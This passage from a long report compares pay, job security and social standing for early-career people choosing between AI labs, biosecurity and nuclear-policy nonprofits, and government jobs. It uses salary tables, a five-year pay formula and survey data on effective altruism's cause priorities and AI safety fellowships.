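| Anthropic, 2026 | Biological safety research scientist | $300,000–405,000 | Doctorate or equivalent experience |

OpenAI offers equity on top of the salary for the first two of its jobs. The salary ranges overlap, and the bottom of OpenAI's range for the red teaming job is below the bottom of SecureBio's. A nonprofit that tests AI can therefore compete with a lab for some people on salary, but it may not once equity is included.

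Nonprofits that don't work on AI have much less chance of matching AI companies' pay. EQL Tech's *Managing Director* (2026), a recruiter's advertisement for one of the most senior jobs at Blueprint Biosecurity, lists a salary of $200,000 to $230,000. Anthropic's lowest salary for a biological safety scientist is $70,000 more than the top of that range. A biologist a few years out of a doctorate could therefore earn more writing tests for an AI model than a senior leader of an organization that works to stop pandemics.

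Pay varies similarly within SecureBio. In October 2025 it advertised for an *NAO Head of Biosecurity Response* at $130,000 to $170,000. The role involved deciding how the group should react if the sequencing found a frightening new germ, and coordinating with government. It required at least five years' experience, an advanced degree and existing contacts in federal health agencies. The maximum salary was still $10,000 below the minimum for the engineer who tests AI.

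This pay gap doesn't prove that SecureBio pays extra for AI work, because software engineers earn more than public health specialists almost everywhere and the two advertisements were most of a year apart. A senior engineer working on the sewage data would be a fairer comparison. Whatever the reason for the gap, a donor has to pay close to technology-industry rates for a biosecurity group to test AI models, but not for it to plan for outbreaks.

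Nuclear specialists can also work for AI labs. According to Axios, Anthropic had 32 openings in July 2026 for people to prevent misuse of its models, including one for an analyst of radiological and nuclear harms. These jobs paid in the mid to upper $200,000s, about what NTI offered its senior nuclear executive the year before.

The graduate wouldn't yet be qualified for most of these jobs. They require a doctorate, years of specialist experience or both, although Anthropic tells applicants not to rule themselves out if they don't meet every requirement. The salaries still matter to her because they change what a career in biosecurity might eventually pay. If she takes the sewage job and later does a doctorate, a lab may offer her two or three times her nonprofit salary.

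A biologist who takes a job at an AI lab might not think of it as leaving biosecurity. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter on global catastrophic biological risks, lists a job at Google DeepMind modeling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats alongside vacancies at biosecurity nonprofits and funders. Her work at a lab may well prevent an attack, but the lab hires her to deal with misuse of AI, and other people still have to monitor sewage data and stockpile masks.

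### Government pay

The British government pays people who test AI models far more than most of its other scientists of the same rank. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised its lowest level of research job at £65,000 to £75,000, which consisted of a base salary of £35,720 and a technical allowance of £29,280 to £39,280. At the highest level, the institute offered £145,000, of which £76,230 was allowance.

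The allowance lets the institute compete with AI companies without raising the salary for everyone at that grade. The UK Health Security Agency, which handles outbreaks, uses the same civil service grades for most of its staff. Without an allowance, a scientist there at the institute's lowest research grade would earn close to the bare salary. The same government thus pays an AI researcher about twice as much as a health scientist of equal rank.

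The allowance depends more on how hard a person's skills are to hire than on which danger they work on. The institute has its own chemical and biological team, and Effective Altruism's job board listed a senior software engineer position on that team in 2026. That engineer would presumably qualify for the allowance while working on biological risk. The graduate can write code, so she could look for the same compromise.

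The American gap is much smaller. Most federal staff are on the General Schedule, a national scale with 15 grades and an extra percentage that depends on local wages. A master's degree normally qualifies a newcomer for grade 9 and a doctorate for grade 11. These were the approximate starting salaries in 2025, before a 1% raise in 2026:

| Grade | Washington area | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (master's degree) | $70,000 | $65,000 |
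| 11 (doctorate) | $85,000 | $78,000 |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would pay a beginner about 8% more than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for a job of equal rank, entirely because of location. The CDC has its headquarters in Atlanta, while the AI center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is in Maryland and falls within the Washington pay area.

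The standards institute has an advantage because it replaces the grades with a few broad pay bands, which let a manager start a good programmer on a higher salary. Federal agencies, including the CDC, can also offer recruitment bonuses. But neither the bands nor the grades allowed a salary above $195,200 in 2025, over $100,000 below the minimum Anthropic offers a biological safety scientist. The US government therefore pays its AI and health specialists on fairly equal terms, and it has trouble competing with the labs for either.

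Federal pay looks much better than pay at the nonprofits. A new graduate with a master's degree can earn $70,000 in a federal job in Washington, more than the Federation of American Scientists offers someone with up to three years' experience. Federal staff also move up the pay scale at set intervals and have a pension.

The CDC's most admired route for beginners is the Epidemic Intelligence Service, a two-year program that trains people to investigate outbreaks. It mainly takes doctors, veterinarians and scientists with doctorates, plus some other health professionals with a master's in public health. A scientist with a doctorate earns roughly a grade 11 salary. Our graduate would probably need several more years at university first, and by then the AI labs would be interested in hiring her too.

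### Pay and recruitment in nuclear security

The US government employs far more people to build and protect nuclear weapons than nonprofits employ to limit them. In *Securing the Future*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, McAllister (2026) examines the people who protect weapons, nuclear material and power plants from theft and attack. She held 17 interviews and a discussion with 12 specialists. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US weapons complex, paid for the study and has an interest in a larger staff budget.

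McAllister calls pay a key factor in attracting and keeping the next generation. She recommends matching salaries in competing technology and industrial jobs, particularly for cybersecurity experts, and helping with housing in expensive areas. Pay matters less in her more detailed evidence. In exit surveys, worries about promotion were a primary or secondary reason for leaving throughout the weapons complex, and retirement was the leading reason at the plants and other sites. Pay was a secondary reason at the national laboratories, mostly where housing was expensive.

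Higher pay may still have helped. A former head of the agency told Congress that turnover slowed after a mid-year raise and more flexible benefits. Both changes came at the same time, so her account can't show which one worked. Turnover had also jumped during the pandemic and might have fallen anyway. In a separate survey of young nuclear workers, salary ranked first among the things that affect whether people stay in a job, and working hours ranked second.

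Median staff tenure at the laboratories, plants and security sites has also fallen from 12 years to eight over the past five to ten years. Training more people only partly solves this. Of 637 students supported by one university program in nuclear security, 48% took jobs in nuclear security and 24% in other industries.

McAllister cites a recruitment specialist who argues that plenty of talented people want to work in the nuclear industry, but that delays and poor communication keep them out. Security clearances and slow federal hiring have a similar effect, since new graduates with rent to pay may take the first job they are offered.

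The study is weak evidence about arms control nonprofits, which it did not cover. The weapons complex struggles to fill vacancies, and some of its jobs are in remote places or involve guarding a site in shifts. A Washington think tank that advertises one junior job may have plenty of applicants and no money for a second position, so a raise would help recruitment less there than in the weapons complex.

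### How secure the jobs are

A salary is worth less if the job may disappear. Suppose a graduate has a one-in-five chance of losing a $70,000 job within a year and would then need six months to find another. That risk costs her $7,000 on average, so the job is worth about as much as a safe one at $63,000. The odds are invented, and the calculation leaves out the worry and the trouble of moving, but it shows why the pension and steady raises in government used to count for so much.

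Public health jobs in the US have become less secure since 2025. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 10,000 jobs, including some 2,400 at the CDC. In October, during a government shutdown, the CDC sent layoff notices to more than 1,300 people and then withdrew about 700 of them, but even the employees who got their jobs back would have good reason to consider other offers.

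Spending has held up better than those layoffs might suggest. The administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut the CDC's budget roughly in half and taken $361 million from BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. Congress rejected nearly all of these cuts, and BARDA's budget rose slightly. But the health secretary withdrew $500 million from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines. A beginner deciding whether to spend years training for this work would have seen the proposed cuts long before Congress rejected them.

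In February 2025 the US government fired about 350 people from the National Nuclear Security Administration and then rehired them. McAllister reports no lasting damage to the agency, but it has other staffing problems. It requested 2,003 staff in its 2026 budget, although it had estimated in a 2020 study that it would need 2,369.

Nuclear nonprofits are vulnerable because they have few donors. The MacArthur Foundation gave an average of nearly $17 million a year in grants from 2015 to 2020, then about $10 million a year in a final three-year program before leaving the field.

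*The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, a 2026 essay by Gross for the Pacific Forum's program for young leaders, puts philanthropic funding for reducing nuclear risk at $40 million to $50 million a year. Gross expects it to fall further because MacArthur had provided about 30% of the total. If his figure still includes MacArthur's share, the other donors give about $28 million to $35 million, less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving alone has given biosecurity in 2026.

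Even the higher figure doesn't pay for many careers. If donors gave $50 million and all of it went on staff costing $100,000 each, including benefits and office space, it would support 500 people. A single large donor's change of mind can therefore eliminate a noticeable share of the field's jobs. MacArthur's exit didn't have that effect everywhere. The foundation's evaluation found that many of the organizations the field relies on had made progress in finding new money.

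Gross writes that opportunities in nuclear policy have narrowed as funders turn to pandemics, AI and climate change, and that younger people find it harder to enter the field and stay. He bases this on a workshop and his own view of the field, and gives no hiring figures. He notes that after the Cold War, arms control scholars who turned to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries and groups kept their funding while the rest of the field shrank. He suggests that nuclear analysts adapt today by working with AI safety researchers on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. A young analyst who does this would improve her chances of steady work but also become easier for an AI lab to hire.

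## Comparing the offers on equal terms

A lab pays partly in shares and expects its staff to live in or near San Francisco. A think tank pays only in cash, but it is in a slightly cheaper city, and working there may cancel part of a student loan. To compare the offers, a graduate has to work out what each would let her buy over several years. Five years is a sensible period for a beginner because it covers a typical four-year share grant.

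### From an offer to spendable pay

We assume the computational biology graduate's lab offer includes a salary of $170,000, which is OpenAI's rate for entry-level engineers, and shares worth $100,000 a year. The share figure is a guess because OpenAI doesn't publish one.

She should start by discounting the shares, because she can't sell them until they vest and because her salary and savings would both depend on one company. The discount doesn't need to cover the chance of a fall, since the market price already allows for that. Anthropic's shares lost about a fifth of their opening price within days of the listing, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warns that the shares insiders can't yet sell could hold down the price for a year. A cautious person might take off 30%, which leaves $70,000 a year in shares and $240,000 in all.

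The next adjustment is for the risk of losing the job. If she has a one-in-ten chance of losing it in any year and would need six months to find another, she loses 5% of her pay on average, which brings the offer down to $228,000.

Tax takes much more. For 2026, the standard deduction for a single person is $16,100 and federal rates rise from 10% to 37% (IRS, 2025), so she would owe about $44,000 in federal income tax on $228,000. State and payroll taxes vary with income, but together they take about 15% from well-paid people in California and about 12.5% from people on nonprofit salaries in Boston or Washington. She would have about $150,000 left.

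The last adjustment is for local prices. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *How much does it cost to live in your area?* ranks the San Francisco area as the most expensive of 387 metropolitan areas, at 115.6 against a national average of 100. FRED's *Regional Price Parities* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis data series, puts Washington at 108.9 and Boston at 108.3. Dividing $150,000 by 1.156 gives about $129,000 at average US prices, less than half of the $270,000 she started with.

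The whole method fits in two lines:

A = (1 − p × m) × (S + (1 − d) × E)

Five-year pay = (100 ÷ P) × the sum over five years of (A − tax on A + F)

S is the year's salary, or the stipend in a year of training, and E is the value of the shares that vest that year. d is the discount on the shares, p is the yearly chance of losing the job, and m is the fraction of a year it takes to find another. P is the local price index. F is the amount the job saves her in student debt each year, and it needs more explanation.

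### Student debt and years of training

Under Public Service Loan Forgiveness, the US government cancels the remaining federal student debt of government and nonprofit employees after 120 qualifying monthly payments, which takes ten years, as Benzinga explains. Frontier labs are for-profit companies, so their staff don't qualify.

An employee gains less from loan forgiveness than the amount the government cancels. Suppose a policy graduate owes $60,000 and earns $68,000 at a nonprofit. The main plan for new borrowers charges between 1% and 10% of income, according to the National Consumer Law Center's guide *Major July Changes to Federal Student Loan Repayment*. At her salary the rate is 6%, or about $4,000 a year. After ten years she will have paid $40,000, nearly all of it interest, and the government will cancel most of the original loan. At a lab she would have to repay the full $60,000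 plus some interest. Forgiveness therefore saves her at least $20,000, or $2,000 a year. If she owed $150,000, it would save her about $11,000 a year.

She gets this only if she completes all ten years, so someone who expects to move to a company sooner should set F at zero. She also has to choose a repayment plan that qualifies. NCLC notes that new borrowers who don't choose a plan go automatically into a fixed one whose payments don't count toward forgiveness. The rules could also change. The Department of Education issued a rule giving itself the power to disqualify some nonprofit and government employers, but two federal courts struck it down in June 2026.

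The length of training matters most to someone who hasn't started it. Suppose a doctorate takes five years on a stipend of $40,000 and leads to a $300,000 job as a biologist at a lab. Over the doctorate and the first five years of the job, her pay averages $170,000 a year, which is what OpenAI's entry-level engineers earn in salary from the first day. Much of the biologist's high salary therefore makes up for the years she spent earning little. Someone who already has the doctorate should ignore those years, because neither offer changes them.

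Some training programs pay well. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025) offered $18,300 a month plus equity, so a resident would earn a year's doctoral stipend in a little over two months.

### Three people and their offers

The graduate can serve as the example of the machine-learning engineer, and a biosecurity nonprofit in Boston is offering her about $100,000. The biology PhD has an offer from Anthropic, where the salary listed in *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026) starts at $300,000, and another from a nonprofit like SecureBio for $125,000. The policy graduate is choosing between a federal job at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for about $70,000 and a junior nuclear job at a Washington think tank for $60,000.

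The policy graduate appears twice because her options change with experience. After three years, she could apply for OpenAI's *Model Policy, Chemical & Biological Risk* role, which asks for at least three years' experience and pays from $207,000 plus equity. Her alternative would be a $68,000 job at a nuclear nonprofit.

Every lab offer below includes $100,000 a year in shares, discounted by 30%. The yearly chance of losing the job is one in ten, except in nuclear policy, where it is one in five because the field has few donors. Only the policy graduate has student debt, and it counts only in the last row because her first two employers would both qualify her for loan forgiveness. Five-year pay is after tax and adjusted to average US prices.

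| Person | Higher offer | Lower offer | Five-year pay, higher offer | Five-year pay, lower offer | Gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | Lab, $170,000 plus shares | Biosecurity nonprofit, $100,000 | $647,000 | $328,000 | $64,000 |
| Biology PhD | Lab, $300,000 plus shares | Biosecurity nonprofit, $125,000 | $920,000 | $400,000 | $104,000 |
| Policy graduate now | Federal AI center, $70,000 | Think tank, $60,000 | $241,000 | $197,000 | $9,000 |
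| Policy graduate in three years | Lab, $207,000 plus shares | Nuclear nonprofit, $68,000 | $727,000 | $231,000 | $99,000 |

The adjustments reduce the engineer's gap from $170,000 to $64,000. More than half of the remaining gap comes from the shares. If they turned out to be worthless, the gap would be $29,000.

Rent could reduce the gap further. The price index covers everything people buy, whereas a newcomer spends a lot of her pay on rent and must sign a lease at today's prices. If San Francisco were 20% more expensive for her than Boston, rather than the 7% the index implies, the gap would be about $49,000.

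Raises, however, would widen the pay gap. The calculation keeps pay flat for five years, but the salary range for some engineers at OpenAI goes up to $445,000, while SecureBio's range for its computing job stops at $140,000. An engineer who earned two promotions at OpenAI would give up far more than $64,000 by her fifth year.

### Which offers a person can really get

Hardly anyone has offers for both a lab engineering job and a think-tank analyst job, though people often compare the two. On the assumptions above, the gap between them is $210,000 before the adjustments and $90,000 after them. The gap between the offers one person is likely to have is $64,000 for the engineer and $9,000 for the new policy graduate, so the usual comparison overstates the policy graduate's sacrifice tenfold. Much of the difference between the engineer's and the analyst's pay is what employers pay for technical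 skill, which the analyst wouldn't receive just by choosing to work on AI.

The engineer could earn a high salary without working on AI safety or at a frontier lab. Software engineers at venture-funded startups receive a median salary offer of $200,000, and a few new computer science graduates get more than $300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The sewage nonprofit would still have to compete with those offers even if every frontier lab stopped hiring.

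For a biology PhD, the pay gap depends on whether the lab makes an offer. Labs have few of these jobs and want deep expertise, so many new PhDs will be choosing between the nonprofit and a university research post at perhaps $60,000, half what the nonprofit pays.

At the other end, a rare student gets into OpenAI's early-career research cohort, which pays $295,000. With the same shares, she would give up about $116,000 a year to take the sewage job, nearly twice as much as an ordinary new engineer would.

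Experienced researchers can stay in AI safety and give up less pay. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) listed $350,000 to $500,000 for work on steering the behavior of AI models. Someone who moved from the bottom of that range to the bottom of METR's would lose about $55,000 a year after the adjustments, and less counting METR's retirement contributions.

### The break-even sum

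The last column of the table also shows each person's break-even sum, the amount she must be willing to give up every year to take the lower offer. If the engineer values the nonprofit job at more than $64,000 a year above the lab job, counting the good it does and how much she would enjoy it, she should take it. The nonprofit job would leave her with about half the spending power of the lab job. The biology PhD would give up 57% of her spending power by taking the lower offer, and the new policy graduate would give up 18%.

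The sum doesn't show whether people do give up that much, which would require evidence on how strongly pay affects their choices. Its importance also depends on a person's circumstances. Someone with $66,000 a year to spend at average prices can live comfortably alone but may struggle to support a parent or buy a house in Boston.

Effective altruists disagree about whether to treat this sum as a donation. Some argue that an engineer who gives up $64,000 a year to do useful work shouldn't also have to donate part of her smaller salary. Otherwise, they say, choosing the more useful job would leave her with less to live on than former colleagues who donate a tenth of their pay. Others reply that she was lucky to have the higher offer, and that someone who earns the same nonprofit salary but never had such an offer may still be expected to give.

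### Taking the lab job and donating the difference

The engineer could also take the lab job, live as she would have on the nonprofit salary, and donate the rest. To live equally well in San Francisco, she would need about $76,000 of her $150,000 in after-tax pay, leaving $74,000. She could donate about $98,000, however, because Americans who itemize their deductions can subtract charitable gifts from their taxable income.

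That is almost exactly one biosecurity salary, but it wouldn't cover the full cost of the job, because an employer also pays for health insurance, payroll taxes and a place to work. If those add 40%, the job costs $140,000 and her gift covers 70% of it. If the shares kept their full value, she could give about $121,000, which still isn't enough. The biology PhD could donate about $175,000, just enough to fund the job she turned down, which paid $125,000. The policy graduate's $9,000 would pay for another analyst for roughly six weeks.

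Anthropic's donation match could multiply the PhD's gift. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the company matches employees' donations at up to three to one. If a new hire got the full rate on her whole gift, her $175,000 would become $700,000 and fund four jobs. Early employees can give even more. A typical Anthropic employee holds roughly $10 million in shares, and half of that would pay for one $140,000 job for about 35 years.

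A donation helps only if there is someone to hire. If the next applicant for the sewage job would do it 80% as well as the graduate, her absence loses a fifth of that job's value while her donation pays for most of another job, so donating is clearly better. But if nobody else can do the work, the data goes unread and her donation can't pay for a replacement. Coefficient Giving finds more promising biosecurity projects than people to work on them, which makes the second case a serious possibility for specialists.

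Nuclear arms control is a better place for this kind of donation. Its funders turned down most of the promising proposals they received. An analyst with a $60,000 salary costs about $84,000 with the same 40% added, so the engineer's $98,000 would pay for one, quite possibly someone who already wants to join the field and can't find a job.

AI fortunes may soon make money less scarce. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the value of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If 1% of that went to biosecurity, it would be more than twice what Coefficient Giving had given the field so far in 2026. A donation from someone starting their career would then matter much less, while another capable biologist would probably matter more. None of this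 is certain, since many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and charities working on global health and animal welfare want the money too.

The plan also depends on the engineer continuing to donate. She would have to live on half of what her colleagues spend every year, though she could stop donating at any time without penalty. If she had a one-in-five chance of giving up for good after each year, her expected donations over five years would be about two-thirds of what she intended. Canelakes reports that even the Anthropic cofounders' pledge to give away most of their shares is "voluntary, revocable". The engineer can partly guard against quitting by putting money each year into a donor-advised fund, an account whose contents can go only to charity. Taking the nonprofit job commits her more firmly because she never receives the extra salary.

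Finally, the lab job has direct effects. If the engineer works on products and thinks speeding up AI is dangerous, her donation has to do more good than her work does harm. That harm may be small if the lab would otherwise have hired someone just as capable, but by the same reasoning, a safety researcher the lab could easily replace does little good there.

The biology PhD has a stronger case for joining the lab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that AI created a serious risk of a major biological attack, with casualties potentially in the millions, according to Axios. If Amodei is right, testing models and blocking dangerous answers could prevent as much harm as a biosecurity nonprofit does, and her donations would add to that. But Anthropic already employs hundreds of people on safety, so she would need reason to think the lab needed her more than the nonprofit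 did.

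## The social standing of AI work

A job at a frontier lab would change the computational biology graduate's social standing as well as her pay. Job postings don't measure prestige, so the evidence on it is much weaker than the evidence on pay. There is good data on which causes members of effective altruism consider most important, but little on whom they admire. Most of the other evidence comes from people who say they felt pressure or saw it around them.

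Prestige also depends on who is judging. Someone who takes a job at an AI lab might impress her student group, while a friend who campaigns against the labs might think less of her.

### Selective programs

People tend to admire programs that are hard to get into. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a lower rate than at Ivy League universities. The figure comes from its author's unpublished research. Students learn these odds from friends who applied, and they can list an acceptance in one line on a CV.

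Acceptance rates make the fellows look more exceptional than they are, because one person can apply to several programs. If 15,000 people each apply to five fellowships and 2,250 of them get a place, only 3% of the applications succeed, but 15% of the people do. Luck also affects who gets in. Some programs get thousands of applications, so reviewers have little time for each one, and the review suggests that the field loses promising people for fairly random reasons. Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for.

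Other fields have selective programs as well, but students are much less likely to know anyone who has been through one. The review estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, roughly ten times the number of Scoville fellowships in nuclear policy and related fields since 1987. A graduate may well know someone who did MATS, an AI safety fellowship that the review calls "quite prestigious", but has probably never met a Scoville fellow, who may be just as impressive. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organizations in the field.

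### Career advice

Students who have never met a fellow may still have read 80,000 Hours. When it shifted its focus to AI in 2025, it kept its older pages online but said it might promote those on other subjects less. It also set a higher standard for listing jobs outside AI on its job board. By April 2026, the careers menu on its website listed nine AI-focused paths first, with pandemic prevention and nuclear weapons further down under "Other top paths".

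In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) calls AI issues the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It wants to reach people aged 18 to 45 who are "unusually high in ability", and its website mostly targets the younger end of that range. A student who reads both statements could easily conclude that able people go into AI.

80,000 Hours reaches far more people with its advice through videos and books than through conversation. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports plans for about 300 advising calls in the next quarter, while one of its videos about an AI failure had over three million views. The update also announces a new edition of the organization's career guide from Penguin Random House, with a chapter on why AI is the most pressing issue facing society. Among 45 organizations that gave usable answers to a survey, the 80,000 Hours job board supplied about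 21% of the top candidates. Because the board lists jobs in several fields, this figure measures the organization's influence on hiring in general rather than its pull toward AI.

80,000 Hours qualifies its ranking. Its list of AI problems includes biological risks that AI makes worse. When it announced its new direction, it called the change a bet that might not pay off and said that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI. But most students never speak to an adviser, and a friend passing on the advice is more likely to remember which problem came first than the caveat about personal fit.

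### Speakers and access

Governments now listen to the leaders of AI labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) recalls briefing the UN Security Council alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic when it met in the autumn of 2026 to discuss a series of AI incidents. A student who watches the speeches can see the standing that lab leaders have, and a new engineer at OpenAI may receive some of the respect people have for the company.

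One meeting about AI is weak evidence that AI crowds out other risks, since the council would presumably have called on different experts for a meeting about a pandemic. Conferences for students probably matter more. If most of the main speakers work on AI, students will line up to meet them and later ask them for advice. A count of speakers by field over several years would show how often people who work on AI are the majority.

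Lab staff also know things that outsiders don't. Chandar and Frazier note that lab staff use models months ahead of those available to the public. According to their essay, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the median OpenAI researcher works. They call the place where this expertise is gathering the "Silicon Tower". Students learn about this work mainly from former classmates at the labs, who can hint at what is coming but can't say much.

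This kind of prestige has a practical basis. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists research that benefits greatly from special access to the newest models, such as testing whether a model has a dangerous ability, or building models with deliberate flaws to see whether safety techniques catch them. A student who admires people with access may be right that they can run better experiments. The argument is much weaker for the graduate's sewage data, where the scarce things are good samples and people who can interpret them.

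### The belief that the ablest people work on AI

A former member of effective altruism, speaking anonymously for fear of reprisals, described the pressure to work on AI safety to Bloomberg. "If you were smart enough or quantitative enough, you would drop everything" to do so, the former member said (Huet, 2023, *The Real Life Consequences of Silicon Valley’s AI Obsession*).

When members discussed that quotation on the movement's online forum, someone from a large AI safety community gave a milder account. This person had also felt a lot of pressure to leave other causes, and had resisted it, but had found the conversations respectful. They said much of the pressure was unintentional and came from being surrounded by people who worked on AI. Both accounts are personal testimony, and they differ on whether the pressure came with contempt for everyone else.

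A critic of the effective altruism movement has described a leaked 2019 document in which staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body, drafted a way to score people who attended its conferences. The draft gave low scores to people who worked on poverty or climate change and the highest scores to those who worked on AI or for the movement's own organizations. The Centre dropped the idea. Because the scores covered more than intelligence, the draft is weak evidence that the staff thought people working on AI were cleverer. It does suggest that a few influential people once considered ranking newcomers partly by field.

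A student can pick up a belief like this from a compliment. An organizer might ask a student who is good at mathematics whether she has considered AI safety, but not ask her friend who is good at interviewing officials. The graduate will probably hear the question often because she writes good code. The sewage nonprofit also needs a good programmer, so her ability alone doesn't settle where she should work.

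### What members of effective altruism rank highest

The best data come from *EA Survey 2024* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025). About 1,850 members of the effective altruism movement rated how much of its resources each cause should get, on a five-point scale from none to top priority.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
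| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

More than twice as many members gave AI the top rating as gave it to biosecurity, but the gap nearly disappears when near-top ratings are included. Members evidently take biosecurity seriously. This community would probably approve of a student who chose it, though perhaps with less excitement than if the student had chosen AI.

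Members who felt highly engaged with the movement rated AI higher than less engaged members did, but the two groups rated biosecurity and nuclear security similarly. People who run student groups and give talks are presumably among the most engaged, so newcomers may overestimate how strongly the membership favors AI. One survey cannot establish why more engaged members rate AI higher. Years in the movement may persuade people that AI matters most, or people who already think so may be more likely to stay.

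The ratings have also diverged. AI has risen steadily since the survey first included it, biosecurity fell between 2022 and 2024, and nuclear security has fallen since 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarized these results in February 2026. Members answered before 80,000 Hours announced its shift to AI, so the shift can't explain the results. If anything, 80,000 Hours was following an opinion many members already held.

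These data measure opinions about causes, and people can rank a cause first without especially admiring everyone who works on it. A member who thinks AI is the greatest danger might still respect someone who stops an outbreak more than an engineer who makes a chatbot faster. A researcher could measure prestige directly by showing members short career histories that differ only in field and asking whom they would most like to invite to speak.

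Some members have argued on the movement's forum that status pushes people toward AI safety. Around 2023, one supported this with a list of paid fellowships, career grants and summers in San Francisco that had no equivalent for people interested in other causes, but warned that the list was written quickly and some details might be wrong. Several of the programs also covered biosecurity, so the list is better evidence that people are drawn away from poverty and animal welfare than that they are drawn from biosecurity to AI. Most of the items were offers of money or training, which would attract newcomers even if they brought no status.

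### Researchers and everyone else in AI safety

Within AI safety, some kinds of work carry more prestige than others. In *AI Safety’s Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in the field, only three of which trained people for anything other than research. Clay had finished a selective program for school students and expected to move on easily, but spent the next six months applying to fellowships without success.

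Clay describes a feedback loop of status. Newcomers see mostly research fellowships, so they treat these as markers of success and compete for them. Fellows can then easily prove to employers that they care about AI safety, which helps them get jobs in management and policy as well. The next newcomers see former researchers in all the good jobs and conclude that research is the way in. Clay points out that the fellowships get thousands of applications a year, while very few people write to organizations to offer other kinds of help.

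To illustrate the bias, Clay imagines two applicants for a senior management job. One became a research manager after doing MATS. The other has a business degree and years of experience managing people at a technology company, and discovered AI safety later. Clay thinks many employers would see the first as more committed, even if the second had put a lot of spare time into the cause.

An experienced hiring manager who replied to Clay would also choose the first applicant, but for a different reason. The manager had taught technical people to manage, but didn't think managers could learn enough about the technical work to set priorities. The manager thought leadership was probably the most prestigious role in AI safety and that policy expertise also ranked high. On this view, former researchers do well because of what they know. But the manager conceded that MATS alumni have an advantage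 because employers understand what doing well there looks like. Of four good hires with less familiar backgrounds, two or three might have been rejected if the person reading their applications hadn't recognized what made them stand out.

Clay's argument rests on about 30 hours of research and on conversations with people in the field, and Clay has only medium confidence in the part about status. The evidence is mostly testimony. The one piece of data is from Rethink Priorities' survey. *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people at a meeting of the movement's leaders which skills would be most valuable. Their top answers were leadership, policy expertise and media work, but leaders' views on what the movement needs don't show whom students look up to.

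*Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field* makes a similar complaint without any figures. Its author thinks people do increasingly elaborate research that looks good to their peers when the boring work of lobbying in Washington would achieve more.

Prestige is hard to separate from pay here. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* observes that most people who run university AI safety groups want to become researchers, although their experience would suit them to recruiting and training others. They usually study computer science, and technical jobs tend to pay better. An organizer who chooses research may be motivated by pay, their friends' admiration or interest in the subject.

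If Clay is right, AI policy and the management of AI safety organizations lose the most. Biosecurity loses only if the same loop also draws in people who would otherwise have gone there. The graduate could be one of them, since the research fellowships recruit programmers and don't require a background in AI.

### Universities

People used to make their names in AI at universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how AI safety research increasingly happens at AI companies and at nonprofits that have more money and move faster than universities. A student who wants to work with the best-known people in the field may therefore have to look outside her department.

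The departures that Chandar and Frazier describe among their friends and colleagues probably influence students more than any ranking does. When an admired lecturer leaves for a lab, students gain a contact there. They may also infer that someone who knows both the university and the lab thinks the lab is better. But the lecturer could have left for the salary or the computing power, so the departure alone is poor evidence that labs are more prestigious.

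Chandar and Frazier chose to stay in academia. Independence gives university work a kind of standing that no lab can offer, because a company's employees can't easily judge what it builds impartially. Their essay is testimony from two people with good careers at well-known universities, and a new graduate without a post like theirs would find it harder to stay independent.

In a biology department, prestige may draw people only weakly toward AI work, or even away from it. Biologists usually judge one another by published work, and an AI lab may not let its staff publish what they learn about dangerous uses of its models. A biologist could do excellent work there for three years and have little to show a university hiring committee.

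### Disapproval of lab work

Some people who worry about AI think a lab job should lower a person's standing. *Selling out to AI companies is bad* argues that one idealistic recruit can't change a thousand-person company with duties to its investors, and that the company will change the recruit instead. Its author concedes that the better path is "not as glamorous" as a job with a rich and well-organized company. Even fierce critics of the labs, then, know that others find the work attractive.

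A reply to *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggested that people consistently underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgment, though it took no side on whether people should ever work at a lab. If this is true, most testimony about prestige is less reliable than it seems. Lab employees would sincerely give other reasons for having joined, and a survey that asked them directly would underestimate the effect of prestige.

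An older argument on the same forum suggests that disapproval used to be mild. A member asked why people who made AI more powerful lost no respect in a movement that widely regarded such work as dangerous, and complained that someone who sold AI for a living had given them little more than a shrug. The member would have had little reason to complain if lab employees were already facing much hostility. Others replied that shunning these people would drive away potential allies, and that members who had joined labs had built valuable safety teams there.

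Bengio's letter is harder to dismiss because he helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI. In October 2026, he wrote to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work, asking those who truly put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He admitted that he had once played down the dangers so he could continue work he loved. He also acknowledged real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than the public has.

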